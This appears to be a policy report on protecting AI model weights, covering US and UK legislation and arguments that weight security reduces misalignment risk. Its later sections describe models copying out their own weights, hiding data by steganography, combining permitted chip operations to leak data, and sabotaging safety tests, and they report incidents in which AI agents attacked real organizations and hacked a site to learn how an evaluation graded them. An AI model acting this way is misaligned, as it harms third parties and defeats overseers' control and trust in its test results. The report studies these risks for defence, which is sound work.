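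The duty would apply to any model the contractor developed, not only those it sold to the Pentagon. In the earlier example, the developer would have to report the theft of its stronger, unreleased model, even though section 1513 would not require it to protect that model. Reports of failed attempts would give officials a better idea of how often states try to steal weights, though the public might not find out.

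Reporting is limited because the deadline runs from when a company discovers a theft, which may be years after it happened. A company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report than one with good monitoring, so officials could easily think the poorly monitored company was more secure.

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a joint bill from Banks and Gillibrand, partly addresses this. Vincent reports that it would also require large AI contractors to describe their security practices, say who has access to their weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. The Pentagon could then look for weaknesses before a theft. These reports would resemble the ones Biden required in 2023, but a later president could not cancel them with an order. The $100 million threshold would spare small firms, but it might also leave out a frontier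 developer with a small contract. A deal worth "up to" $200 million could also lead to a dispute over whether the maximum or the amount spent counts.

The FRONTIER Act would cover developers without Pentagon contracts. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would treat unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident even if it harmed nobody, which would close the loophole in California's definition. The bill would also create a public registry of frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

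Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act takes the most intrusive approach. It would require providers to register frontier models and give the NSA their weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill's text (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. That definition would remain useful for longer than a computing threshold as training becomes more efficient, but developers would find it harder to tell in advance whether their models met it.

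If the NSA had the weights, it could test a model thoroughly without depending on the developer's cooperation. It would also hold copies of every covered American frontier model, and a spy who got into that collection could take them all. Fines would start at $100,000 for each day a model stayed on sale in breach of the rules, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A large developer would probably comply for reasons other than the minimum fine.

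### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The next defence act is the reporting duty's best chance of becoming law soon. Banks has said bipartisan language in the act would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats, and he named Chinese nationals working in American laboratories as a particular concern, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A House subcommittee's draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a separate Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

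A more ambitious amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, calls for strategies to protect the weights of advanced AI and the core insights behind it. It also calls for a study of whether the Pentagon should lead a centralized, highly secure project to develop artificial general intelligence, which Lawfare describes as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thinking. Such a project would resemble the hypothetical government project in Crawford's playbook. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.

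The House bill, H.R. 8800, would also extend until 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) warned that the law would otherwise expire in December 2026, leaving defenders less able to exchange warnings. A lapse would also affect frontier developers, because much of the help that the White House and outside experts want to give them is shared intelligence.

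The disputes holding up the bill have little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). By October the two chambers were trying to reconcile their texts.

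On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December. Thune said the defence bill could pass if it were attached to another bill. However, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes unresolved disagreements over military funding and limits on operations against Iran. A new Congress, with a Democratic majority in the House, begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

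## What the United Kingdom has done

The UK government has published advice on protecting model weights since October 2023, seven months before RAND's full report, and in January 2026 it announced a research programme on the subject. No UK measure now in force requires AI developers to follow the advice. The UK does not appear to have any law that mentions model weights, whereas the US Congress has included them in one defence act and may add them to another.

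### Advice from the Bletchley summit to Seoul

Shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. DeepMind and others did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces a letter from earlier that month, with a heading on securing weights.

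On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain. The fourth of its nine processes is "Security Controls Including Securing Model Weights". Officials explained that someone might steal a model "before important safeguards have been applied". They suggested that companies identify, track and protect their valuable assets, including weights. They also suggested checking suppliers' security, screening staff according to their roles, and logging queries, because some attacks require many queries to a model. The threats they considered included hostile states, terrorists and insiders.

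Most of this advice would apply equally well to other businesses, such as banks. Officials did not specify which attackers a developer should be able to withstand, and they offered little advice specific to protecting a very large file, such as limiting outgoing data. They also wrote that the paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". They suggested that developers might need to tell security agencies directly how they protect models during development. Three days later, Biden required the largest American developers to make a similar report.

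In November 2023, the National Cyber Security Centre published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* jointly with CISA and partners from 16 other countries. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and RAND were among the contributors. The guidelines are recommendations, written mainly for companies that build products on existing models. They distinguish an attacker who acquires the weights from one who reconstructs a model's abilities by querying it. The agencies recommended "standard cyber security best practices" to protect the weights from being acquired. RAND soon judged such practices inadequate against a capable state.

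The agencies also advised developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the model file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the string, so a customer can use it to check that nobody has tampered with the model. Hashing doesn't protect against theft, since a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, so at least eight of the twenty had not. METR found that every policy it had studied included a promise to secure the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly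 sophisticated thieves. The promises are voluntary, and each company decides when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection.

### A code of practice for every kind of AI

The government next tried to turn its advice into a standard. *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, published in May 2024, proposed a voluntary code that the government would then take to a global standards body. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) received 123 responses. The final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, reports that 80% of respondents endorsed the plan.

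The code has 13 principles, which techUK's *Government responds to call for views* lists in full. The fifth is to identify, track and protect assets. The last is to dispose of data and models properly, which matters for weights because a thief could still use a forgotten copy on a retired disk.

The code sets a baseline for all AI, so the same principles apply to a hospital's scan-reading software and to a frontier model. A baseline that broad cannot require shielded rooms or custom chips. On RAND's scale, it is closer to SL1 or SL2 than to a defence against states.

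In April 2025, ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code. A standard isn't binding by itself, but buyers can write it into contracts and regulators can refer to it. The code's provisions could therefore become binding in other countries, even though the code isn't binding in the UK.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics worried that work on misalignment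 would suffer.

All the government's examples concern people misusing a model, not stealing one, and the AI Security Institute's published work since then has been similar. Judging by their titles, none of the posts on its blog through late October 2026 is about spies or criminals stealing weights. Many are about misuse, and many others are about models that might escape control. In 2025 the institute released RepliBench, which tests whether AI systems can replicate themselves, and in March 2026 it released a test of whether they can break out of the confined environments in which developers run them. An alignment research fund that it runs with partners had reached £27 million by February 2026.

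The blog is an incomplete guide to the institute's work, because the institute has reasons not to publicize research on how to steal a model or prevent the theft. One program on weight security is public.

### The research program on protecting weights

On 29 January 2026, DSIT, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre asked companies and researchers for information to guide a joint program on secure AI infrastructure. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes the program's purpose as research on "cutting-edge methods to protect model weights and other sensitive assets". It lists theft of weights first among the possible results of an attack, followed by exposure of data, tampering or disruption, and damage to security by autonomous AI agents already in use.

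The government proposed eight areas of research:

| Area | What it could do for weights |
|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Control what passes between a trusted network and a less trusted one |
| Trusted computing | Provide evidence that machines are running only approved hardware, software and weights |
| Digital rights management | Make weights harder to copy by encrypting them and restricting how programs can read them |
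| Confidential computing | Protect weights while a chip is using them, including from side channels |
| Advanced cryptography | Let computers process data while exposing less of the data or the model |
| Monitoring of internal links | Detect intruders, or weights on the move, on the fast connections between chips and storage |
| Observability | Collect the records needed to notice and investigate a break-in |
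| Defence against adversarial machine learning | Stop people from working out a model's contents from its answers |

Several of these would help fill gaps that RAND and the SL5 Task Force identified, especially in chip security. But all eight are technical, and better chips would not stop someone from bribing an employee who is allowed to export the weights. Britain's National Protective Security Authority publishes voluntary guidance for companies on screening staff.

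In one reply, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group at the Linux Foundation, warned that standard cloud security often leaves weights accessible to the cloud provider's own administrators, and recommended treating the provider's infrastructure as untrusted. The consortium promotes the technology that would solve this problem, but the problem is real for Britain, which wants to be "a trusted location for frontier AI development and deployment". An American developer renting computing power there would need protection from the data center's staff as well as from outsiders.

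The call was open for a month. It offered no funding or contracts and imposed no duties. The government planned to use the replies to choose research priorities and design pilots, and it said it might publish a short summary. The government's page for the call still listed no outcome in May 2026, and it is unclear whether any pilot has started.

### Data centers and the cyber security bill

Britain also wants far more computing power within its borders. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* of January 2025 promised "secure" infrastructure and at least a twentyfold increase in sovereign computing capacity by 2030. The government has since chosen AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps data centers get planning permission and electricity. It does not appear to have made that help conditional on protecting model weights. The zones would be an obvious place for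 security conditions like those in Biden's order on federal land.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centers and managed IT providers subject to Britain's cyber security rules, require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, and raise fines, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Parliament had not passed the bill by 30 November 2026.

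The bill would help protect weights stored in British data centers, though the government's announcements about it don't mention weights. A thief who used a researcher's stolen password to copy a model might not need to attack the data center itself. Secret copying also doesn't disrupt service, so whether the operator had to report it would depend on how the final text defines a serious attack.

In October 2026, ministers promised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* to explore how the bill and related rules could protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight. They also said they would look at how organizations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. If reportable near misses included a model's failed attempt to copy out its weights, Britain would collect information that no general American rule yet requires.

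### Testing and diplomacy instead of command

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Britain could set rules for DeepMind's London offices and staff, but Google can store weights in other countries. The rules also would not apply to the other leading developers' American sites, so Britain has to rely on persuasion for most frontier weights.

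The United Kingdom's main asset is the AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after release and works with developers to fix weaknesses in their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In April 2024 the institute agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, they jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. The institute has since partnered with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

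In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. They think its access to unreleased models has been under threat. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) similarly describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute also depends on the US government. On its face, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied to British government testers too.

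These tests measure a model's abilities and how well its safeguards work, not how well the developer protects the weights, but they help show how much a thief would gain. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In July, the institute and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Stealing weights may therefore save an intelligence service that wants a model for hacking somewhat more time than Epoch AI's general average of four months suggests.

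The institute also has to secure its own testing. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations, and it later tightened the security of its testing environment. Developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model also have to consider the tester's security, especially if testing requires a copy of the weights.

Britain can also use diplomacy. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He has proposed that people should be able to control AI systems, that developers should be open about risks, that independent experts should check their work, and that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Keeping AI from bad actors is the proposal closest to weight security.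 The institute will also publish proposed international standards, which could include security requirements for weights if other governments wanted them.

### How Britain and the United States differ

Neither country has a general security standard for model weights, but the United States has more relevant law, including section 1513, California's SB 53 and the export powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. Britain has only a pending bill, which would apply mainly to operators of data centers and other services. Britain also risks less by waiting for American rules, because they would cover most of the companies concerned.

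Neither Britain nor the US administration has published a budget for weight security. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The full £700 million would pay for only a small part of the SL5 data centers that Nevo priced at tens of billions of dollars. However, Britain has not proposed building such sites, and research on secure chips or network gateways costs much less.

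The governments also describe the threat differently. American documents on weights are mostly about foreign spies, by which officials usually mean China's. British officials named hostile states, terrorists and insiders in 2023, and emphasized criminals and weapons when they renamed the institute. Their 2026 call for information refers to "sophisticated attackers" without naming a country.

By November 2026, the British government's most prominent concern was losing control of the model itself. The institute warned Burnham in a letter, which the government published, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (AI Security Institute, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute added that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems. Burnham told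 a parliamentary committee the next day that humans must always retain control over AI. This focus could bring funding for defences against models that copy themselves, or it could draw attention away from spies. The research program on secure infrastructure is so far the clearest British attempt to address both threats, because it covers weight theft and AI agents that undermine security from inside.

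## The case that securing weights also reduces the risk from misaligned AI

Some safety researchers and AI companies go further than the British program and claim that protecting a model's weights from spies also makes misaligned AI less dangerous. They have four main arguments. A thief would run the model with fewer precautions than its developer would. A developer with a secure lead has more time for safety work. A model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer would face many of the same barriers as a spy. Protection against tampering makes it harder to change a model's aims secretly. Each argument depends on a different assumption, so one could be wrong without undermining the others.

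People who worry about misalignment took an early interest in weight security. RAND thanks the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving among the experts who contributed to its 2024 report, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, among those who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. According to Filan (2024), in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security team and then became director of Palisade Research, which studies models' hacking abilities to understand the risk of losing control of AI. The RAND contributors' involvement doesn't show that they accept all four arguments, because the report covers only theft and RAND says its experts don't all support its conclusions.

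### A stolen model in less careful hands

Karnofsky made the first argument in a podcast interview included in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He argued that a state that steals the weights can retrain the model, which could undo whatever had made it aligned. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, adds that theft makes someone more likely to run a highly capable model "without adequate control and oversight".

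Much of the risk from stolen weights is misuse. A thief who trains away a model's refusals gets a more obedient model, which can be misused but isn't necessarily misaligned. Theft can also increase the risk from misalignment in two ways. Retraining may give the model aims that the thief didn't intend, especially if the thief lacks the developer's tests and expertise. The model may also have been misaligned before it was stolen. The developer can limit that risk in its own copy by monitoring the model and shutting it down if necessary, but it can't do either with a stolen copy.

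Suppose the developer has a 2 percent chance of losing control of the model in a given year, and a less careful thief has a 10 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the theft raises the chance that at least one of them loses control from 2 percent to about 12 percent. If the thief also had a 2 percent chance, the theft would raise it to only about 4 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the argument depends on the thief being less careful than the developer.

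Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, reflects this assumption. It recommends security against the strongest attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers bound by one would not have to secure their weights against each other.

The first argument also assumes that the thief could not soon get a similar model another way. Google says it may recommend less security for a model if others with similar abilities are publicly available and less well protected. The argument is therefore strongest for unreleased models.

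*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* applies the same reasoning to a developer's hardware and software suppliers. It predicts that irresponsible or malicious groups will attack these suppliers too, so protecting only the developer could still let an incautious group obtain a powerful system.

### Time for safety work

Karnofsky also argued that security is worth having even if it can't stop a state forever. A harder theft costs more, carries more risk and takes longer, and by the time the thief succeeds, the developer may have a better system. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that even a billion dollars, the budget RAND assumes for a top-priority operation, would be "peanuts" to a state. Karnofsky replied that attackers often fail at difficult operations, and that a state might hesitate if it thought it would be caught and punished.

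Extra months reduce the risk from misalignment only if the developer spends them finding and fixing problems in its models rather than training the next one. Anthropic has made a conditional promise to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

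Theft could therefore shorten the delay. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs five months to make its model safe. If a competitor steals the weights after two months and Anthropic finds out, the lead may be gone, and Anthropic would then be free to continue with three months of safety work left. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to. Even a suspected theft could have this effect, because a developer that suspects one can hardly be confident of its lead.

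Security also slows safety research along with other work, so some of the time that security protects is lost. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers who have less access to the latest models, wait for permission to run experiments, and can't export large amounts of data in case the data reveal too much about the weights. Some of these experiments would test how a model responds to different kinds of safety training.

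In the earlier example, if security slowed safety research by 20 percent, six protected months would produce 4.8 months of work. That is much more than the two months before the theft, but slightly less than the five months Anthropic needed. The second argument therefore depends on how much the security measures slow researchers down. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, suggests joint investment in security research to reduce such slowdowns.

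### A model that copies out its own weights

In the third argument, self-exfiltration is a form of theft by an insider. A model does not normally have access to the file that holds its weights. To copy the file, the model would need a tool to run commands on a machine that can read it, or would have to get a person or another program to copy it. The model would then have to send the copy out of the developer's network and find enough chips elsewhere to run it.

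A spy stealing a model's weights and a misaligned AI trying to copy itself out would each have to read the file and get it out of the network, so barriers at those two steps can stop both. Google writes in its framework that security measures "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues relies on the same overlap.

Monitoring can also cover both human and AI insiders. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". An account that suddenly starts reading parts of the weights file should attract attention whether a person or a model is using it.

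A limit on outgoing data would also apply to a model trying to send out its own weights. Suppose the model could read its weights and hide them in its answers. A token can carry about two bytes, so one copy writing 100 tokens a second would need more than 300 years to send out 2 terabytes. If 10,000 copies shared the work, they could finish in about twelve days. The developer would therefore have to limit the combined output of all the copies.

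This argument assumes that the model has a reason to move its weights and can't remove the barriers. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to take on critical security engineering tasks, which could give a misaligned model the chance to weaken the software that confines it. Limits built into hardware are safer in this respect, because a model can't raise them by changing software.

### Hidden changes to a model's aims

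The fourth argument is about integrity, which in computer security means preventing unauthorized changes to data and systems. Someone might alter a model's weights directly, or plant examples in its training data that make it behave badly in certain situations. The model could then pass ordinary tests but serve an attacker at critical moments. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, the researcher Tom Davidson warns about "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group.

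RAND's 2024 study did not cover integrity, but later documents do. Google's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorized modification of weights as well as theft, since either could let someone remove the safeguards. The draft SL5 standard also covers sabotage and poisoned data. Anthropic plans to check its logs for training processes or data that conflict with its published constitution, which describes how its models should behave. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends internal controls on everyone with access, "up to and including the company's CEO".

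A cryptographic hash of the finished weights reveals any later tampering with the file, but it can't reveal poisoned data used in training. To prevent poisoning, a developer has to control who can change the data and training code, review those changes, and keep a record of them.

The same controls could help against a misaligned model that works on its successors. Anthropic warns that models used extensively inside AI companies could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence used to judge their safety. A model could pass on its aims this way without copying its weights. If another reviewer has to approve every change to the training data, the model would have to get its changes past that reviewer, as a human saboteur would.

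These measures help only if the developer's approved version has acceptable aims. Ordinary training by well-meaning staff can also produce a misaligned model, and integrity measures would then protect that model from unauthorized changes. They therefore address deliberate misalignment much better than accidental misalignment.

### Spies, employees and models

RAND's benchmarks and the draft SL5 standard are aimed mainly at human attackers. The table also covers a misaligned model doing its normal work, such as writing code and running experiments, with the access staff have given it. The entries are inferences from how each measure works, not test results.

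| Measure | Does it hinder an outside spy? | Does it hinder a human insider? | Does it hinder a model doing its normal work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Yes, there are fewer places to break into | Yes, fewer employees can reach a copy | Partly; it can't find stray copies, but the servers that run it still hold one |
| Restricted interfaces | Yes, a stolen login may not be enough to copy the file | Yes, staff can use the weights without being able to copy them | Yes, if the code it writes can't run next to the weights |
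| Limits on outgoing data | Yes, if the spy uses the network | Yes, unless the insider carries out a disk | Yes for the weights, but not for ordinary answers, code or small secrets |
| Two-person approval | Yes, one stolen account isn't enough | Yes, unless two people collude | Only when an action needs approval |
| Protected hardware | Yes, controlling the host computer isn't enough | Yes, even an administrator can't easily read the weights | Partly; it blocks direct reading but not misuse of permitted operations |
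| Personnel vetting | Partly; it makes planting or recruiting an employee harder | Partly; some people pass and later turn against the company | No |

The clearest gap is in vetting, because investigators can check a job applicant's record and interview people who know the applicant, but a model has no comparable history outside the company that trained it. The closest equivalent is to study the model itself. Anthropic plans to systematically assess how its Claude models tend to behave, including by examining their internal workings, and to have people try to defeat its auditing methods. The results are harder to interpret than those of a background check because, as Anthropic notes, a model may be able to detect tests and manipulate them.

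Two-person approval works best for rare and obviously sensitive actions. The draft SL5 standard requires at least one employee from the most heavily vetted group to help approve operations on the weights. A model that tried to export its weights would need this approval. However, a model working as a programmer might take thousands of small actions a day, and the company would lose most of the benefit of using it if two people had to approve each one. The approvers might also rely on the model's own explanation of what its code does.

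Protected chips can refuse to run unapproved code, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that current designs can't prevent "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines several permitted operations to get data out. A human insider could try this too, but a model that writes and runs code all day has many more opportunities. One possible solution is to let the chips run only fixed blocks of code that reviewers have checked for leaks, both individually and in combination. According to the draft, this could make the system harder to build.

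Limits on outgoing data have to let a model's useful work through, and that work may contain something harmful. A model could use steganography to hide an encryption key or a message in an ordinary-looking answer. The draft tells developers to monitor for this.

The most important gap is that all six measures are designed to protect weights, and a misaligned model may not need to move them to cause harm. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it said that the dangers from models able to automate AI research "generally do not depend on model weight theft" but involve sabotage inside the company. A model might put a subtle flaw into a safety test. Restricted interfaces and approval rules could help prevent this if the developer extended them to research code, but keeping fewer copies of the weights and limiting outgoing data would not.

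The draft standard also lets developers choose different building requirements depending on whether they are worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and what the draft calls "autonomy threats". A site could therefore be well protected against theft and still lack some of the measures its builders would have chosen if they had also been worried about misaligned models.

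### Security as a condition for going further

Some AI companies have treated weak security as a reason not to continue, because they think a developer should not build a dangerous model it can't protect. Anthropic's first such policy, published in 2023, made conditional commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards, for example against theft of the weights, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organization, notes that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not implement the measures in time.

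Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe. Its policy now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It thinks the whole industry should have security of roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach SL4 before it builds such models.

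Karnofsky defended the change in a forum post also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic should at least be trying very hard to meet the standards it says everyone should have to meet, since by its own account anything less is not enough.

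Google's framework links security levels to what a model can do:

| What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Reason and conceal its actions well enough that Google can't rule out its seriously undermining human control | No particular level; Google must judge the security adequate |
| Speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 |

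The first row deals most directly with misalignment and is the only one without a recommended security level. At that stage, Google relies more on assessing the model's behaviour and, where needed, adding safeguards such as monitoring its reasoning. Google can accept weaker security than the other two rows recommend if it matches what other developers use for similar models, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It acknowledges that RAND did not design its levels for these dangers, but uses them because they are the most useful reference available.

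These policies show that two leading developers see a connection between weight security and misalignment. They are weaker evidence that the connection will affect what the companies build, because each company can go ahead without reaching the security level it recommends. Karnofsky suggested in the podcast that governments could make the condition binding. If they ever required a license to train frontier models, his one requirement for it would be about information security.

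### Where government policy joins the two aims

Security may be easier to agree on than other AI safety measures. In another interview in the 80,000 Hours compilation, Tantum Collins, who has worked on AI policy at the White House, agreed with Wiblin that strict cybersecurity for frontier models could attract a broad coalition. National security officials want to keep dangerous technology from adversaries, and people worried about human extinction want to keep it from anyone who might lose control of it.

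S. 4656, the U.S. Senate bill on military AI, connects weight security to misalignment most directly. Its definition of a reportable incident lists theft of weights by people under the same heading as cases in which a model "autonomously attempts to exfiltrate" them. It also covers a model's attempts to get unauthorized access to systems that contain weights, so a contractor would have to report an attempt that failed before any copying began. The bill matches the third argument because it treats the model as a possible thief.

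The bill also reflects the fourth argument. Contractors would have to report unauthorized changes to training data, saved versions of a model, safety filters and monitoring systems. They would also have to report deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action that they had not already disclosed to the Pentagon. Officials could then learn about a model that sabotaged research even if its weights had not been moved. The bill would not require contractors to put defences in place.

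The link between weight security and misalignment is looser in NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that directs national security agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Better methods for steering a model and correcting its behaviour would help with misalignment, even if the agencies want them for other reasons. The memorandum also includes integrity in its definition of AI security, and Government Executive describes the memorandum as an attempt to protect AI systems from foreign manipulation as well as theft.

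However, the research instruction is in a different section from the offer to help companies secure their technology, and the White House does not connect the two. The research also has no deadline. Agencies are to pursue it "in fulfillment of mission requirements", so they may focus on the systems they use themselves rather than on models that developers keep for internal research. The memorandum does not require agencies to check whether security measures built against spies would also stop a misaligned model.

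Enacted federal law does less to address misaligned AI. Section 1513's list of threats includes tampering and poisoned data, which fit the fourth argument, but it does not appear to include a model copying out its own weights. The NSA could cover misaligned models in its voluntary guidance under section 6601.

California's SB 53 comes closer, requiring a large developer's safety plan to cover both weight security and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for either.

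## The case that the security agenda does little for alignment or harms it

Securing a model's weights does not change how the model behaves, so skeptics doubt that it does much for alignment. Some also argue that the security agenda draws attention away from alignment research, encourages companies and countries to race, keeps evidence from outsiders who need it, and could make a conflict between the United States and China more likely.

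### Misbehaviour that moved no weights

In 2026, developers and testers disclosed several cases in which AI models attacked real systems or people while working on assigned tasks. No model copied out its own weights in any of these accounts.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, there would be about a 90 percent chance of this happening at least once in ten runs.

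Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models also broke into outside organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking evaluations built by the same partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) reports that hundreds of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

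A developer could make its weights impossible to copy and still have incidents like these, because the models acted through tools and connections they were already using. The same is true of models that the companies use internally. The research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

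Outside reviewers have also given safeguards little credit for the lack of a catastrophe so far. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the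 report. If they are right, the main reason for reassurance will disappear as models improve, however well Anthropic protects the weights.

People who favour weight security can accept these criticisms and reply that they never meant it to work alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among several measures for blocking harmful actions by misaligned models, along with isolating models during training and tests and reviewing code changes. Weight security can also help stop an attack by a model. If Mythos 5 had first copied itself to a computer elsewhere, its attack would have continued after the test was shut down.

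Better security engineering would also have prevented some of the incidents, since a properly closed network would have kept Claude away from the four organizations. But it would not have made the models less willing to attack. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The objection therefore succeeds against treating weight security as a form of alignment, but not against using it as one barrier among several.

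### Whether security has displaced safety

Institutions have limited money, staff and attention, so a government that starts to think of AI mainly as a security problem might neglect alignment. Critics feared this when the UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, but its record since then gives little support to that fear. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech as topics but kept alignment, and it has since published far more on models that might escape control than on weight theft. Its publications may leave out secret work, so a breakdown of its staff by topic would be better evidence.

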